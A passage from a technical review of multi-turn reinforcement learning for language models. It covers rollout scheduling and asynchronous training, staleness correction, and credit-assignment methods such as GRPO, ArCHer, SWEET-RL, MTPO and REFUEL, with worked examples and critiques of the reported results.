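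S(t) = e^(−t/10) · Σ (t/10)ᵏ / k!, with k running from 0 to 7.

All 256 have finished by time t with probability (1 − S(t))²⁵⁶. The expected time until the last one finishes is the area under the remaining probability,

∫ [ 1 − (1 − S(t))²⁵⁶ ] dt ≈ 184 seconds,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Waiting at the end costs much less because the slow turns in a conversation tend to be offset by quick ones, and hardly any conversation has eight slow turns.

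The software could also start a new conversation whenever one finishes. This keeps every slot filled, so the cluster completes 256 conversations every 80 seconds on average.

| Schedule | Time per 256 conversations | Places in use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for everyone after each turn | 490 s | 16% |
| Wait for everyone at the end | 184 s | 43% |
| Replace each conversation when it finishes | 80 s | 100% |

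These figures overstate the loss in one respect, because the last conversations on a GPU speed up when the others finish. They may also understate it, because response lengths can have a longer tail than an exponential distribution, whose 99th percentile is 6.6 times the median. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DORA* that the 99th percentile of response length was more than ten times the median, both on a public set of maths problems and in production training at their company, Meituan.

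### Measured bottlenecks

Most published measurements come from tool-using agents, which interact with a command line, a test suite or a game rather than with a person or another model. *PEARL* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Rollouts took 81.8% of the execution time, even though they had four times as many GPUs as training.

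Increasing the number of GPUs from 16 to 24 cut rollout time by only 10.3%, because each GPU had fewer rollouts to work on but still had to read the weights for every token. Zhu and colleagues estimate that with unlimited GPUs, each handling one rollout at a time, rollouts would still take 216 seconds and training 164. The remaining rollout time would come from the turns within each rollout, which have to happen in order however many GPUs are added.

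They also measured how prefill interrupts decoding. In a stretch of rollouts with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, prefill handled about 97% of the tokens in 26% of the time, and decoding slowed whenever a new observation arrived. Running prefill and decoding on separate GPUs avoids the interruptions but requires transferring caches between them. The best such arrangement was 9.7% faster than sharing GPUs when the batch size was 32 rollouts, but sharing was 6.1% faster when it was 96.

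Gao and colleagues profiled synchronous training on 16 H800 GPUs, using Qwen3-8B on FrozenLake, a grid game, and Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Rollouts took over 70% of training time. Three quarters of them finished within the first 30% of the rollout phase, so much of the cluster then sat idle until the rest finished. Prefill accounted for 77% of tokens with Qwen3-8B and 86% with Qwen3-32B.

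With the 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, reusing cached text raised rollout throughput by up to 3.4 times. The benefit was largest when GPUs were scarce. Gao and colleagues also ran rollouts on the spare capacity of GPUs that were serving customers and used only 19% of their computing power on average. This raised average training throughput by 1.31 to 1.46 times with ordinary GRPO, but it is only possible for organisations that have underused GPUs.

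Xu and colleagues kept training synchronous and made the rollouts faster. They ran Qwen3-32B on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs with agent tasks from production. When the GPUs had spare capacity, the system used similar earlier rollouts to guess several upcoming tokens, which the model checked all at once. This raised throughput by 1.4 times. When the GPUs were full, checking guesses was no longer worthwhile, so the system sent each request to where its cache was stored. This raised throughput by up to 1.6 times over veRL, a widely used training framework.

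Cache growth, repeated prefills and waiting for stragglers should also occur when two models converse, since they come from taking turns over a lengthening text. The percentages may differ, because a partner model needs decoding time and GPU memory for its weights and cache, while a compiler needs no GPU memory. Guessing from earlier rollouts may also work less well in open conversation than in code, where the same strings recur often.

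### Training while conversations continue

In asynchronous training, the trainer updates the weights while other machines continue to produce rollouts. Miles requires separate GPUs for training and inference. Finished rollouts enter a buffer, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough are available. The cluster needs more inference machines if the buffer is always empty. A buffer that is always full means the trainer is slower than inference, so rollouts wait while the weights that produced them become outdated.

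Chen and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.2, another 744-billion-parameter model, on 64 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, half for rollouts and half for training. The model solved command-line tasks of up to 30 turns. Up to 128 rollouts were in progress at once, but only about 90 to 100 were generating text while the others waited for tools. The median training step took 263 seconds over the first 30 measured steps. *Miles v0.1* gives no synchronous run for comparison, so the test shows that training at this scale is feasible, but not whether it is faster than synchronous training.

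Asynchronous training makes some data stale. If the trainer updates the weights every 30 seconds, then a conversation of 80 seconds lives through two or three updates before it even ends. Developers therefore set a limit K and require

(current version number) − (version number that wrote the rollout) ≤ K.

Raising the limit on how old the training data can be keeps the machines busier, because the system waits less and holds back fewer new rollouts, but the policy then learns from older behaviour.

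When new weights arrive mid-conversation, the system can load them immediately and continue. The early turns then come from an older policy than the later ones, so Miles labels each rollout group with the oldest policy version used to generate any part of it. The cache is also out of date because it was computed with the old weights. Recomputing it from the whole conversation fixes this but takes longer as the conversation grows.

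DORA avoids both problems by keeping several versions of the policy running at once. Each conversation finishes under the version it started with, while new conversations use the newest version. As older conversations finish, the system moves the remaining ones onto fewer machines and gives the freed machines to the newest version. Caches can move between machines running the same version, so the engine rarely has to repeat a prefill.

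Hu and colleagues compared DORA with other schedules by training a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems. DORA processed 1.65 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training on 64 H800 GPUs and 2.12 times as many on 128. It was only 1.17 and 1.11 times as fast, respectively, as a system that swaps weights in the middle of a rollout, so most of the gain comes from no longer waiting for the slowest rollouts. The paper also reports an 8.2-fold speedup, but this refers only to the part of rollout time that didn't overlap with training, which fell from 14.9 to 1.8 minutes.

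Over 100 training steps, rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training. They rose somewhat more slowly with a staleness limit of 3 than with a limit of 1, so producing more rollouts per hour doesn't necessarily speed up learning by the same factor.

The gains were larger when Meituan trained its own model, with about 500 billion parameters, on 4,096 processors. Rollouts ran 3.6 times as fast as in synchronous training on maths and tool-assisted reasoning, and up to 6.2 times as fast on tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench. The second figure comes closest to measuring conversations between two models, because the agent in τ²-bench talks with a customer played by a language model. Both figures cover only rollouts. Hu and colleagues report that end-to-end training was two to four times as fast across different jobs.

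*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes how the team adapted DORA for a 560-billion-parameter model with up to 32,000 simultaneous task environments on about 400 machines. They removed the waiting points within rollouts as well, so that the model could write its next turn in each environment as soon as that environment replied. They also separated prefill from decoding and moved caches to ordinary computer memory when the processors ran out of their own.

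Even so, the processors on average carried only about 63% of the requests they could handle. The team had limited how many new requests went to older versions of the model, to keep the data fresh. Balancing the training data caused another delay. Each batch had to contain a reasonable mix of more than 20 task domains, so the trainer sometimes waited for slow domains while rollouts from fast ones piled up. The team then started extra rollouts in the slow domains.

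Xu and colleagues prefer synchronous training partly because short rollouts reach an asynchronous trainer first and can dominate the early batches. Some systems discard rollouts that are still unfinished when the trainer has enough data, which makes the imbalance permanent. When the rollouts are conversations, this could discourage clarifying questions, because they lengthen a conversation and only improve it later.

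### Correcting for stale conversations

The trainer can partly correct for stale data by comparing the current policy with the one that wrote the rollout. For each token it computes the importance ratio,

r = π_now(token | conversation so far) / π_then(token | conversation so far).

If the older policy had a 20% chance of choosing a word and the current policy has a 30% chance, then r is 1.5. The trainer gives the word 1.5 times the weight because the current policy would choose it 1.5 times as often in the same context.

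Large ratios can make the update erratic, and most methods therefore clip them. The usual formula, from an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, maximises the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is the advantage and clip moves r to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. With ε = 0.2, a good token stops gaining from further increases once its ratio passes 1.2. But a bad token with a ratio of 10 keeps its full tenfold weight, because A is negative and the minimum selects the unclipped term.

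*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by ignoring every token whose ratio falls outside the range, whatever its advantage. The range is 0.7 to 6 for maths with tools and 0.2 to 4 for programming.

Longer conversations are harder to correct because the exact weight for a whole conversation is the product of the ratios of all the tokens the policy wrote, and small differences add up. For example, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, a typical difference of about 5%. Over n tokens, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of σ = 0.05 · √n. If that logarithm follows a bell curve, N weighted conversations carry about as much information as N · e^(−σ²) fresh ones.

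A set of 256 conversations is equivalent to 137 fresh ones when each has a single turn of 250 tokens, but to fewer than two when each has eight such turns. The trainer would in effect learn from only the one or two conversations that happened to receive enormous weights.

Practical systems avoid this product. DORA, Miles and the method of Hou and colleagues weight each token separately. The LongCat team use a ratio for the whole rollout but normalise it for length, so that it doesn't explode as the text grows. Both approaches reduce the noise but introduce an error. A token's ratio corrects for how likely the policy is to write it at that point, but not for how likely the policy is to reach that point. If an older policy generated a question that the current one would no longer generate, training still treats everything after the partner's answer as though the current policy had reached that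 point.

### Training without groups

GRPO adds a further delay because it compares several rollouts of the same task. A finished rollout can't enter training until the slowest one in its group is done. In the illustrative example, an average conversation takes 80 seconds, but a group of eight takes about 124 seconds to complete. The quickest conversations wait longest and become the most stale.

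Hou and colleagues use one rollout per task and train on it as soon as it ends. They replace the group average with a value model, a second network trained to predict the reward from any point in the rollout. The value model needs about as much memory as the policy, a separate training phase beforehand, and two updates for every policy update.

They tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B. GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed after about 160 steps. With their two-sided clipping, GRPO stayed stable and solved 27.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The single-rollout method solved 29.8%, and the untrained model solved 23.0%.

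Clipping seems to have improved scores more than the switch to single rollouts did, at least on the AIME 2025 maths competition. GRPO scored 84.2% before its collapse, two-sided clipping raised this to 93.5%, and adding single rollouts raised it to 97.3%. Hou and colleagues don't report how much time the method saves, but it could still be useful with human partners because it doesn't need repeated conversations.

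### Two faults in the records

The importance ratio is valid only if the trainer has the right tokens and probabilities. Multi-turn training can corrupt both without raising an error.

The first fault arises because a tokeniser can split the same text in several ways. Suppose the policy writes "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy". The software turns them into text, adds the partner's reply and converts the whole conversation back into tokens for the next turn. If "unhappy" now becomes a single token, the trainer will compute the probability of a token the policy never chose. The software can also change the record by deleting earlier reasoning or changing the spacing in a tool call.

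Miles prevents this by storing the original tokens and converting only newly added text. It also checks that each returned message matches the stored one. But the loosest setting compares only the visible text, so two messages with the same text and different tool calls count as identical. The trainer could then train the model on a tool call that the agent never made.

If the two models use different tokenisers, the software has to keep a separate record of the conversation for each. Each record should also mark which model wrote each part. Otherwise the policy would be rewarded or penalised for its partner's words.

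The second fault arises because inference engines and trainers do their arithmetic differently. They may use different numerical precision or batch sizes, or add numbers in a different order. The same weights can therefore give the same token slightly different probabilities, so the ratio can differ from 1 even when the current weights generated the data.

The difference can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. *Miles v0.1* gives an example in which the inference engine uses experts 2 and 7 for a token, but a tiny numerical difference makes the trainer use 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which was not used to generate the token. Miles can record the inference engine's choice of experts and reuse it in training. This record takes up roughly 60 megabytes for a rollout of 32,000 tokens in a model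 with 60 layers.

Miles can also limit the effect of any remaining differences by capping the ratio at 2, as the GLM-5.2 run did. A stricter mode makes both engines compute identical probabilities for the chosen tokens, but it slows the rollouts and so far supports only two small models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

### How much of the 2023 complaint remains

Lambert's remark that few companies could synchronise conversations between models no longer describes multi-turn training in general. Meituan has used DORA as its default since 2025, and anyone can download Miles. Developers can now avoid most of the waiting he had in mind if they accept some stale data and do a lot of engineering. They still have to choose the staleness limit by hand, and a cautious limit leaves capacity unused, as the LongCat team's 63% shows.

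There is less evidence on conversations between two models, and the least when both are learning. None of the speed-ups above comes from a run that also trained the partner. Such a run would need a second trainer and a second stream of weights, and it would weaken the correction for stale data. The partner's probabilities normally cancel out of the importance ratio because the partner hasn't changed since it replied. If it has changed, an exact correction must include its tokens too. In the illustration with eight turns, a partner that writes and changes as much as the policy would double the number of tokens to correct, and 256 stale conversations would be worth about a hundredth of a fresh one. Developers can avoid this by holding the partner fixed for a while, but then the policy trains against an outdated opponent or user.

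## How can one reward at the end of a conversation teach each turn?

A finished rollout gives the trainer one number, but the policy may have written eight turns to get it. Some of those turns helped and some did harm, and the number doesn't show which. GRPO, the method that compares several rollouts of the same task, doesn't try to find out. For G rollouts with returns R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

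Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean ) / ( std + δ ),

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the G returns, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As Lambert explains, every token in the rollout then gets the same value.

### Four conversations

Suppose the policy tries one ambiguous request four times. In the first three conversations it opens with a useful question, and in the fourth it guesses. The first two succeed and have a return of 1. The third fails because the policy misuses the user's answer, and the fourth fails because the guess was wrong. The mean of the four returns is 0.5 and so is their standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (They would be ±0.87 under the other common convention for the standard deviation, which is one of several choices that affect the estimate, as *OR Else* (2026) points out.)

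GRPO therefore penalises the question in the third conversation as heavily as the mistake that came after it. Grouping the conversations by first turn assigns credit more fairly. Those that opened with the question have an average return of 0.67, and the one that opened with a guess has a return of 0. The first turn's credit is its group's average return minus the average over all the conversations, which is 0.67 − 0.5 = +0.17 for asking and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for guessing. The later turns get the remaining credit.

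| Conversation | First turn | Return | GRPO, every turn | Turn by turn: first turn | Turn by turn: later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask | 1 | +1 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| 2 | Ask | 1 | +1 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| 3 | Ask | 0 | −1 | +0.17 | −0.67 |
| 4 | Guess | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The question now gets the same small credit in all three conversations, and the turns after it get the blame for the third conversation's failure.

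GRPO's credit is correct on average. Before dividing by the standard deviation, it gives the three questions +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, which also average +0.17. The undeserved penalties cancel out over enough conversations, but this takes many conversations. If eight turns each contribute an equal and independent amount of variation to the return, then seven eighths of the variation in any turn's credit comes from the other seven turns.

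GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every conversation succeeds or every one fails, because all the advantages are then zero. When Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, such groups made up 39% of groups for an 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for a 14-billion-parameter one. In groups that are almost uniform, dividing by a small standard deviation makes the advantages large. If one conversation in eight succeeds, every turn in it gets an advantage of 2.65, even if the success was a fluke.

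The comparison by first turn worked only because three conversations opened the same way. That rarely happens in free text, so developers need another way to estimate how well a conversation usually goes after a given turn.

### Learning what a turn is worth

One option is to predict the return with a value model, also called a critic. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early method of this kind for language models, uses a critic that scores whole turns instead of tokens. If each token counts as a step, a conversation with eight turns of 250 tokens has 2,000 steps, and information about the final reward has to travel back through all of them. In one of the paper's tasks, an existing token-level method took more than ten days to converge, while imitating successful conversations took less than a day.

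ArCHer trains two models. Q(s, a) predicts the return from sending message a in conversation s, and V(s) predicts the return from conversation s before the policy has written anything. After each message, the trainer reduces the squared error

( Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′) )²,

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after the partner's reply and γ is the discount factor. V is trained in turn to match the average Q of the messages that the current policy would write.

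The formula uses the predicted value of the next situation in place of the conversation's actual outcome. Suppose V has learned from many conversations that they usually end well once the user has clarified the request. The question in the third conversation then gets a high Q because it led to a clarified request, even though the policy handled that request badly afterwards.

To update the policy, ArCHer has it draft new messages within stored conversations and scores each draft by its Q minus V. This step needs no partner. The critic can also keep learning from old conversations, which helps when the partner is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as methods that learn only from the current policy's conversations. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters.

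The savings depend on the critic correctly judging messages that nobody has replied to. If it overrates an odd message, the policy learns to write it. The paper warns of severe overestimation when all the data is old and no new conversation can correct the error. The critic also uses a lot of memory, since Q and V are both language models and the method keeps a delayed copy of each.

### Showing the critic the answer

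A critic can judge each turn more easily if it has information about what the user wanted. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic the reference solution to the task but withholds it from the policy. The critic can then judge whether a question asked about a detail that was really missing.

The method came with a set of tasks called ColBench, in which an agent works with a simulated collaborator for up to ten rounds. In the programming tasks, the agent gets a rough description of a Python function and has to ask about the rest. The collaborator is a language model that can read the reference code and answers questions in plain language. The reward is 1 if the finished function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the design tasks, the agent proposes a web page, and the collaborator describes how it differs from a reference page. The reward is a similarity score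 between the two pages. Each kind has about 10,000 training tasks.

Training has two stages. The first uses pairs of stored conversations about the same task, one with a better outcome than the other. The critic gives every turn a score A, and the model of which conversation is better is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the totals:

P(conversation 1 is better) = σ( Σ A(turns of 1) − Σ A(turns of 2) ).

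Because only the totals have to match the outcomes, the critic must learn which turns affected the outcome. The second stage uses the critic's score for each turn as the policy's reward for that turn.

The critic is a language model, and a turn's score is the average log-probability it assigns to the turn's tokens. The usual alternative is to add a new output layer that produces a number. That alternative generalised worse in the paper's experiments, which the researchers attribute to how different it is from the next-word prediction the model first learned.

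A critic can score a policy using knowledge the policy lacks and still give it the right signal on average. In the example from the first section, 60% of users meant the first reading of an ambiguous request, and asking which reading they meant was worth 0.85 for every user. For a user who meant the first reading, guessing is worth 1. If the policy asks half the time, a critic that knows this user's meaning gives the question an advantage of −0.075. For a user who meant the second reading, guessing is worth 0 and the question's advantage is +0.425. The average over users is 0.6 × (−0.075) + 0.4 × 0.425 = +0.125, the same advantage that a critic without the extra knowledge should give. The policy can't tell the two kinds of user apart in its first turn, so it learns from the average.

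On ColBench, SWEET-RL raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the other multi-turn methods. With it, a model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on these tasks. The gain is useful, but the method needs a reference solution or something like it, which is available for programming exercises but not for a request for advice about a difficult colleague.

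### Comparing similar moments

Two papers from 2026 avoid a critic and look for turns that can fairly be compared. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a hidden note before every message, listing what the task requires, what the user hasn't yet supplied and what the last few tool calls returned. The software reduces the note to a short key that omits particular values, so an agent booking a table for two can have the same key as one booking for six. Turns with the same key form an anchor group if they come from at least three rollouts of the task.

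Within an anchor group, a turn's extra advantage is

( G − average G of the anchor group ) / std,

where G is the return, discounted by 5% for every turn that remained, and std is the spread of rewards for the whole task. The trainer adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Early in training, 30% of turns found a group, and by the end 48% did.

This method would still penalize the question in the third conversation. All four first turns answer the same request, so they form one anchor group, and the question's score in that group still depends on the failure of its own conversation. Ignoring the discount, the question gets −1 from GRPO and another −1 from the anchor group. The mistake that follows gets −1 from GRPO and −1.33 from its anchor group, because the average return from that situation was 0.67. The mistake is therefore penalized only slightly more than the question. The method should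 help more when rollouts have, by chance, reached quite different situations. For example, if the agent never heard the date that the user gave, its next turn is compared only with other turns in which the date was missing.

Bao and colleagues trained agents with simulated users whose sentences each had a 40% chance of not reaching the agent. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. On the shop tasks in τ²-bench, the larger model's lead over GRPO was only 3.5 points.

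These gains are less certain than they look. Three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, more than the smaller model's gain on ToolWOZ. The new method also started from a model that had first been trained to imitate 33 of its own dialogues, while the GRPO runs did not. This extra training probably doesn't fully explain the gains, since another method that started with the same training but used a different advantage formula did much worse than GRPO on ToolWOZ.

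Zhao and colleagues use the partner's next message to judge each turn. The turn was probably useful if the user supplies the detail that the agent asked for, and probably wasn't if the user objects. Their simulated user attaches a label to each of its messages, which the agent never sees. Confirming, finishing or supplying requested information counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing the goal counts as −1, and vague replies count as 0. The software converts each label to an advantage as GRPO does, by comparing it with the labels at the same point in the other rollouts, and adds half of that to the ordinary advantage.

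Suppose the user answers the question in three of the four conversations and objects to the guess in the other. The labels are then +1, +1, +1 and −1. The question in the third conversation receives −1 + 0.5 × 0.58 = −0.71, which is still a penalty but a smaller one than before. The questions that led to success receive +1.29, and the guess receives −1.87.

Both versions used the same simulated user, starting model and training settings, and differed only in how they assigned credit. Averaged over nine groups of customer-service tasks and three training runs, the success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

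Almost all of the larger model's gain comes from two of the nine groups, both concerning telephone faults, where its success rates rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Its average over the other seven groups rose only from 43.7% to 44.0%, while the smaller model's average over those seven rose from 35.9% to 38.6%. Zhao and colleagues give the plausible explanation that in the telephone tasks the user has to change settings on the device and report what happened, so the next message shows directly whether the last instruction worked. A shopper can't see whether the agent has edited the right database record.

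Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reactions mattered, with a single run for each condition. The smaller model did slightly worse with labels attached to the wrong turn, or with randomly assigned signs, than with no labels. Its average fell to 15.1% when every sign was reversed. The reactions clearly carry information, but real users don't label their messages, so someone would have to infer the labels from the text. They leave that for later work.

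### Comparing whole conversations: MTPO

Some conversations can be checked for success with hidden tests or a booking database. Most have no such check, so a judge has to decide which of two conversations went better. Two methods start from these comparisons, and their developers tested both with simulated partners.

The first is multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), from Lang and colleagues. Most methods turn comparisons into scores, but not every set of preferences can be expressed that way. Suppose judges prefer warm conversations to brisk ones, brisk to thorough, and thorough to warm, each time by 70% to 30%. No scores fit these preferences, because warm conversations would have to score higher than themselves. A policy that uses each style a third of the time is still a sensible goal, since no other policy would beat it in more than half of comparisons.

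MTPO looks for such a policy in general:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation by π to one by π′. This is an equilibrium of a game between two policies, and in this game both end up playing the same one. A KL penalty of strength α for straying from a reference policy μ guarantees that there is only one equilibrium.

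The theory assumes that the two conversations start from the same prompt and that the judge's preferences are symmetric. If the judge prefers one conversation with probability 0.7, that probability must stay the same when the order is reversed. A judge that favours whichever conversation it reads first violates this assumption. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can compute and store an exact value for every turn in every possible conversation.

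That value, Q(x, y), is a probability minus the penalty. The probability is that a conversation which has reached point x and continues with message y will beat a new conversation that the current policy generates from the opening prompt. A turn therefore has to be better than the alternatives at that point, and the point itself has to be worth reaching.

The update, a form of mirror descent, is

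π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1−αη) · e^(η·Q(x, y)),

where η is the step size. The first two factors keep the new policy near the reference and near its previous version, and the third shifts probability towards messages with a higher Q.

Suppose the policy asks a question first half the time and guesses half the time, and the judge prefers a conversation that begins with a question over one that begins with a guess 70% of the time. Against the current mixture, asking wins 60% of comparisons and guessing wins 40%. With η = 1 and no penalty, the update multiplies the odds of asking by e^(0.6 − 0.4) = 1.22, so the policy now asks 55% of the time, and so does its opponent at the next step. Lang and colleagues prove that repeating this with smaller and smaller steps brings the policy to the equilibrium. Their bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the number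 of steps.

The version for language models trains a policy and a critic that scores whole turns, estimates Q from pairs of conversations, and drops the factor that keeps the policy near its previous version. The proof doesn't cover these changes, so the evidence for this version comes from experiments.

In the main experiment, a teacher explains a topic to a student who has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work. Both were small models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on dialogues that Google's Gemini wrote. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences, using a written description of good teaching.

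In one single-turn baseline, the judge compared two replies and estimated their effect on the rest of the conversation. In the other, the software continued the conversation from both replies, and the judge compared the results. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred one method to another over 1,000 conversations. "Single-turn RLHF" is the first baseline, "multi-turn RLHF" learns scores for whole conversations, and the MTPO figures are for its best variant.

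| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF preferred to single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO preferred to single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO preferred to multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The 95.1% may be a slip, since the paper gives 6.9% for the same comparison the other way round, which implies 93.1%.)

With the smaller model, going from single turns to whole conversations helped only a little while the method still used scores. Replacing scores with direct comparisons helped more. With the larger model, both changes helped a great deal.

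Single-turn RLHF did no better when its labels reflected how the conversations turned out. With a smaller judge, this version won 48.5% of its comparisons with the version whose labels ignored outcomes. Lang and colleagues suggest that outcome-based labels become outdated as the policy changes. MTPO won 63.4% of its comparisons with the version trained on outcome-based labels.

They also tested a task with a numerical reward, in which a car dealer tries to get a high price from a simulated customer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached 58.4. MTPO, which was trained only on which of two conversations had the better price, reached 57.1, so using comparisons instead of the true score lowered the result only slightly. When trained on a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because the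 models were small and the settings artificial.

### Learning from the policy's own histories: REFUEL

The second method addresses a different fault in single-turn tuning, which often trains the policy on conversation histories that another model wrote. In use, the policy has to continue from its own earlier replies, which may be longer or vaguer, or contain mistakes that the other model didn't make. Statisticians call this mismatch between training inputs and real ones covariate shift.

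Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, propose a method named REFUEL that trains on conversations by the current policy. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy talks with a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The software picks one turn at random, returns to that point and has the policy write a different reply.
3. The policy and the simulated user continue from the new reply to the end.
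4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. The trainer adjusts the policy so that the change in its preference between the two replies matches the difference in reward.

The objective at each turn is to maximise the expected return minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy π_t. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each reply y by e^(η·Q(s, y)) and divides by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. That constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply at a given point. Subtracting the equations for two replies y and y′ removes it, and the policy can be fitted by minimising

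( (1/η) · [ ln( π(y|s) / π_t(y|s) ) − ln( π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s) ) ] − [ r − r′ ] )²,

where r and r′ are the rewards of the two finished conversations. Their difference is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the replies, because the conversations were identical up to that point. No critic is needed.

In the ambiguous request from the first section, asking was worth 0.85 and guessing 0.6. A single pair might give a difference of 0.85 or −0.15, depending on what the user meant, and these differences average 0.25. With η = 1, the odds of asking rise by a factor of e^0.25 = 1.28, so a policy that asked half the time now asks 56% of the time.

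REFUEL is guaranteed to produce at least one policy during training that does nearly as well as a comparison policy, provided two assumptions hold. The fitted differences must be accurate on average for the current policy's conversations, and the comparison policy must not depend on conversations that the training policy hardly ever has. Gao and colleagues say one shouldn't expect the best policy overall, because methods of this family can't explore strategically. Lambert complained in 2023 that RLHF doesn't explore, and training on whole conversations evidently solves only part of that problem.

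In the main test, Llama-3.1-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, played a user who asked follow-up questions. The policy was Llama-3-8B, and GPT-4 judged how often its conversations were better than those of the untrained model in 500 test cases. The single-turn baselines optimised only the last turn, using histories either from a dataset or from the current policy. A further baseline optimised every turn but used histories from the dataset. With the same kind of regression loss throughout, the average win rates over five turns were:

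| Who wrote the history | Only the last turn optimised | Every turn optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Current policy | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Fresh histories and long-run rewards each add about 2.5 points to the win rate, and together they add 5. With 500 cases, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2.2 points, so each 2.5-point gain is small relative to the noise, though the pattern is consistent.

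REFUEL's advantage appears late in the conversation. It won 55.2% of comparisons on the first turn, less than several of the single-turn methods, and 58.6% on the fifth. This late advantage is the basis for the paper's claim that its 8-billion-parameter model outperforms Llama-3.1-70B in long dialogues. The claim is true of the fourth and fifth turns, where REFUEL won 57.2% and 58.6% and Llama-3.1-70B won 53.0% and 55.4%. Averaged over all five turns, however, Llama-3.1-70B was ahead by 61.2% to 56.6%.

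In a second test, the user's questions came from existing dialogues, so they didn't change with the policy's replies. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogues, and the best baseline won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, the dataset from the first test, REFUEL won 79.6%. The baseline that optimised every turn on old histories won 34.4% there, so that training made the model worse.

Gao and colleagues left methods with a critic out of their comparison because of the memory those methods need, so the results don't show whether REFUEL is better than something like ArCHer. REFUEL also has to return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue from there twice, which a simulated user can do but a person can't. MTPO is easier to imagine using with live partners, since two different people could hold its two conversations.

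### Labels for whole conversations

Human judgements of whole conversations provide little information for the work they take. Suppose each conversation has eight turns, with 250 tokens from the policy and 50 from its partner in each turn. A rater comparing two conversations reads about 3,600 words, which takes about 15 minutes. The rater then gives one answer, which provides at most one bit of information about 16 of the policy's turns.

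A rater can instead follow a single conversation and choose between two candidate replies at every turn, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. This rater reads slightly less and gives eight answers, but those answers reflect only how good each reply looked at the time. Developers get more labels this way, though for an easier question than the one they care about.

*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the widely used preference datasets consist mainly of single-turn pairs and pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. A reward model trained on them has hardly any examples of a conversation going wrong gradually.

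Li and colleagues generated such examples without human raters. They took the beginning of an existing conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant. In one version the assistant answered normally. In the other, it first rewrote each of the user's requests into a related but different one, then answered that one well. The finished conversation leaves out the rewritten requests, so the assistant seems fluent but repeatedly answers something the user didn't ask. Li and colleagues added 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on all of them.

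In a test, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and the reward model picked one. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those produced with a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the gap generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard and mostly single-turn test, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, largely because of better results on reasoning.

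Gemini wrote the training pairs, played the users in the test and judged the outcome, so the reward model may partly have learned what Gemini rates highly. The worse conversations in the pairs are bad because individual replies miss the point, which a reward model can detect one turn at a time. The method doesn't deliberately produce turns that look poor at first but help later, so the results give little reason to think that this reward model would score a clarifying question correctly. Li and colleagues also used it only to choose among replies, not to train a policy.

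## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Most of the methods in the previous section trained policies on conversations with a user simulator. Such a policy helps people only if the turns that work with the simulator also work with people.

### How a simulator takes the user's place

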